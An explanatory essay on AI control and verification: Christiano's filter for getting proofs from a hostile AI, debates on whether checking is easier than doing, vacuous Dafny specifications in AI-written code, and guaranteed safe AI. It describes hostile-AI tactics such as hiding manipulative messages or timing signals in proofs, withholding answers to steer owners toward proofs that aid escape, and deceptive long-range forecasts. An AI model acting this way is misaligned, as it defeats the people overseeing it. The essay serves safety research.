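Bob accepts that this might work. Nobody reads anything the AI wrote, and a false proof fails. People chose the theorem, so the AI can only decide whether to supply a proof. But he thinks the system is now useless.

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) tried to get the proof itself out of a hostile AI. Letting through any valid proof would be risky, because the AI could choose one that also contains a message meant to manipulate its readers, much as a generator could hide seven letters in its choice of cap set. Christiano's filter therefore reports only whether the AI supplied a valid proof, and always after exactly ten minutes so that the AI can't send signals through timing. The owner then reconstructs a proof from many such reports.

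Suppose a problem has three solutions, 0110, 1011 and 1101. The owner asks the AI for one that begins with 0, and the filter reports a success. The AI then fails to supply one that begins with 00, so the second digit must be 1. It also fails on 010, so the third digit must be 1, and a success on 0110 completes the answer. If the AI does its best each time, the owner always gets the first solution in numerical order, and the AI has no influence over which solution that is. This takes about two questions per digit, but Christiano mentions another method that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

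A success shows that a solution exists, because the filter has checked one, but a failure may only mean that the AI withheld it. If the AI withholds 0110 at the first question, the owner ends up with 1011. Christiano proposed using a new copy of the AI for each question, rewarding it for a success and destroying it for a failure. Readers objected that some copies might sacrifice themselves to steer the owner toward a proof that would help a later AI escape. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The objection doesn't apply to Alice's simpler system, because people learn nothing when the AI withholds a proof.

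### Which urgent problems are theorems?

Alice's example of a useful question is whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Bob, who works on AI safety, asks how the answer would save the world. He says researchers in his field rarely know in advance exactly which theorem they need. He estimates that Alice's machine would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades and his own by a week or a month. If the AI could also suggest theorems, it would be more useful but would have many more ways to influence people.

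In 2026 people got the answer to Alice's question in a way that resembled her machine, because the Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the proof after mechanical checks alone. Even a bare yes would have been valuable, since many other results depend on the hypothesis.

Other theorems from that November had more urgent consequences. They concern lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Several US encryption standards rely on structured lattices.

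In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers assessed the threat. At present, the new attack on these standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. But scaling the standards up would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. Other theorems in the same release strengthen the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

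Bob's doubt about the value of theorems therefore looks weaker now. But a bare yes to "Does a quasi-polynomial attack exist?" would have needlessly alarmed everyone who uses these standards. Cryptographers had to study the algorithm to learn that the attack does not break the standards today.

His point about choosing theorems has held up better. Machines could attempt Erdős's problems and the Riemann hypothesis because people had spent decades deciding what to ask. But as proofs become easier to produce, it becomes worthwhile to state more practical problems formally. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) limits someone's liability. One reader replied that the hard part would then be writing down the right thing to prove, although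 easier proofs also make it easier to revise the statement and try again.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Outside mathematics, people disagree about how often checking an answer is easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that tasks of this kind are everywhere. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, while checking whether it works properly is quick.

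Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks such cases are misleading. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had not noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to remove flaws that buyers don't see. He thinks Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy, and that this explains why Christiano is more hopeful about delegating AI safety research to AI. Wentworth expects the delegated research to have flaws as hard to see as those in his household goods.

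One of his examples is a product that 100 workers build together and that fails if any part is bad. The product fails, and he wants to know whether his own part was good. Suppose that each part independently has a 99 percent chance of being good. The product then works with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. After a failure, the chance that his part was bad is

$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.99^{100}}\approx 0.016.$$

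The failure raised it only from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. Even a clear result for the whole product provides almost no evidence about one worker's contribution.

Wentworth also imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app. He can't easily tell whether the code has security holes, and he thinks stating formally what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the code. Wei's website could have the same problem, since a user can see at once that photos load but not that strangers can read private messages.

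Several readers defended delegation. One pointed out that buyers have little time to study each product and can still benefit greatly from goods with hidden flaws. When this reader learned more about a popular product, they usually found that its makers had solved problems they had never thought of themselves. Another reader suggested that a good reviewer can reject code that is too hard to follow, leaving only the flaws that the reviewer misses while confident in the code.

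A further reply distinguishes problems that need too much computation from problems that nobody can specify. For a hard counting problem in mathematics, someone can describe a slow program that tries every possibility. Wentworth had said that choosing the best fridge by his own long-term values lies outside NP, but he can't state those values precisely enough for anyone to describe a program that finds that fridge, so more computing power would not help.

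AI can make some of this checking easier. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says people find it much easier to judge a possible bug that a language model points out than to find the bug themselves. This supports Christiano's side when the claim is that a particular flaw exists, but it helps less when the claim is that no serious flaw remains, because a critic that reports nothing may have missed something.

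The two sides are therefore often talking about different claims and stakes. A shopper can live with an undetected flaw in a fridge, but delegation is much riskier when one missed flaw could ruin the whole project.

### Proving that code is correct

Software is the closest practical extension of machine-checked mathematics. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers can give a piece of code a postcondition, which is a statement that must be true when the code finishes. The verifier then tries to prove the postcondition for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only some inputs.

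The following program should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The postcondition, after `ensures`, requires only that the result is not negative. The program always returns 0, so Dafny accepts it, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. The example follows one by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*. A correct specification for a nonempty list needs two conditions:

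$$r\in\text{nums},\qquad x\le r\ \text{ for every }x\in\text{nums}.$$

With only the first, a program could return 3. With only the second, it could return 8.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often AI-written programs have this kind of problem. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using a method from an earlier study, whose example prompt contained no postcondition. The table shows the results on three sets of programming problems. The last two columns are percentages of the accepted programs.

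| Problem set | Accepted by Dafny | Has any postcondition | Postcondition uses the separate specification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The last column undercounts the programs with a useful postcondition, because a postcondition can be meaningful without using the separate specification. But around nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had proved properties such as the program eventually stopping, but nothing general about whether its answers were right.

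Requiring a postcondition does not ensure that a specification is complete. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which AI agents write the specification, the code and the proof, and each verified piece of code must have at least one postcondition that refers to the specification. Among its verified programs, 11.5 percent failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8 percent failed on a harder set. If the tests and the translation from Dafny into the final language were correct, the failing programs' specifications must have missed something the problems required. On the harder set, 7.8 percent of 6,870 attempts produced a verified program that also passed the tests.

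Models do much better when they receive the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could write code and a proof that it met a given specification. They succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. These percentages do not rank the languages fairly, because the mix of tasks differed and Dafny and Verus find much of a proof automatically. The best result on the narrower task of proving existing Dafny code correct rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. The Lean figure is probably out of date too, since Claude has now written Lean proofs with millions of lines.

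Even here, some specifications were wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications that AI had translated between languages and found a handful with trivial solutions. The AI had dropped a condition from some of these, and the people who wrote the originals had left one out of the others.

Most of these tests use small programs. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that programs in earlier Dafny collections averaged only 19 lines. By contrast, Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but de Moura wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) that nobody was formally verifying the compiler.

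Engineers already use proof assistants on parts of large systems. In May, de Moura described Cedar, an Amazon language for rules about who may access what. Its developers wrote a model of its behaviour in Lean that is about a tenth the size of the working Rust code. Every night, about 100 million random tests compare the two. This is some evidence against Wentworth's claim that a specification takes as much work as the code, though short specifications can still be hard to write. The assurance is mixed, because proofs about the Lean model cover every case but the tests linking it to the Rust code do not.

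A Google engineer proved that one unchecked lookup in an image decoder always stays within its array. A proof like this is useful because the property is easy to state and a violation could be dangerous. But it does not show that the decoder produces the right picture.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, another of his 2010 posts, describes a way to run a dangerous AI entirely in encrypted form, so that it can't affect anything outside. The AI would have to design a successor, which could communicate with the world only if it passed an automatic test of whether it is friendly to people.

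One reader doubted that any proof technique could certify a finished AI designed by a hostile superintelligence, though such techniques might help well-meaning programmers preserve their intentions while building a system. The reply was that a superintelligence could find the proof itself if people had a formal language for defining friendliness. Both sides agreed that writing such a definition would be very hard.

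In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general programme, called guaranteed safe AI, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

A warehouse robot shows what such a proof would establish. If the robot moves at speed $v$ and its brakes slow it at a rate of at least $a$, its stopping distance is at most

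$$\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose that in the world model, braking always reaches 5 metres per second squared. A robot moving at 2 metres per second then stops within 0.4 metres, and a verifier can confirm that it never hits a stationary person it detects half a metre ahead. But on a wet floor, where braking might reach only 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs a metre to stop, so it hits the person even though the proof is still valid.

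Critics object that nobody can prove the world model itself is accurate. Physics has good equations for brakes, but there are no comparable equations for how people, markets or governments will respond to an AI's actions. Measurements can support a model, but it may still be wrong under conditions that nobody has measured.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the model. They propose making the model cautious and open to inspection. It can cover a range of possibilities instead of one prediction, and the operators can compare it with what happens and switch to a safer mode when the two diverge. In the robot example, the model could assume the weaker brakes from the start, and the robot could slow down whenever the floor is more slippery than the model allows.

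This reduces the risk without removing the problem. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to $\varepsilon$ whenever the model is adequate, and the chance that the model is inadequate is $\delta$. Then

$$P(\text{harm})\le \varepsilon+\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is one in a hundred, the total is about one in a hundred, and a stricter proof would barely lower it. The value of $\delta$ has to come from measurements and judgement, which are much better for brakes than for the behaviour of a society.

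In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker raises two practical objections. First, explicitly written software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will still use systems that are hard to verify. Second, limiting AI to a tool that only gives advice is unstable, because someone can ask it for the best next action, connect the answer to a robot and repeat. The speaker still wants verification as one safety method among several. For example, a proof about the robot's brakes would be worth having even if no proof could cover everything else the robot might do.

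### Questions without a test

Some important questions currently have no test, even an unreliable one. Whether governments should keep moving to today's lattice standards depends partly on attacks that nobody has found yet. CIRG recommended continuing, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. The group also advised combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace one scheme quickly. These precautions limit the damage if the cryptographers have misjudged the danger.

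A plan with hidden effects decades from now is harder to guard against. People can carry it out in stages and stop if early results look bad, but that helps only if the harm appears early enough to reverse. An AI's record on short-term forecasts is also limited evidence about its long-term ones, since it could forecast next month well and be wrong, or deceptive, about the next 30 years.

It may become clear whether a research direction is worthwhile only after someone has pursued it. Davis knew FunSearch well when he judged it one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, and only later did AlphaEvolve's results count against that judgment. If an AI recommended a research programme, the people judging it would face the same delay, and they might know less about the subject than Davis did.

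One proposal is to break such questions into smaller ones. In Christiano's scheme, a person does a little work on a question and passes parts of it to AI assistants, which divide them further until each piece is easy. Wentworth objects that this repeats the problems of delegation at every level. If the person who divides the question leaves out an important consideration, correct answers to all the parts will not reveal the omission.

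Another is debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and point out each other's mistakes to a human judge. One reader of Wentworth's post observed that the closest existing example is the debate among people about AI safety, in which well-informed people still disagree. The reader expected Christiano to concede this but argue that superhuman debaters would do better.
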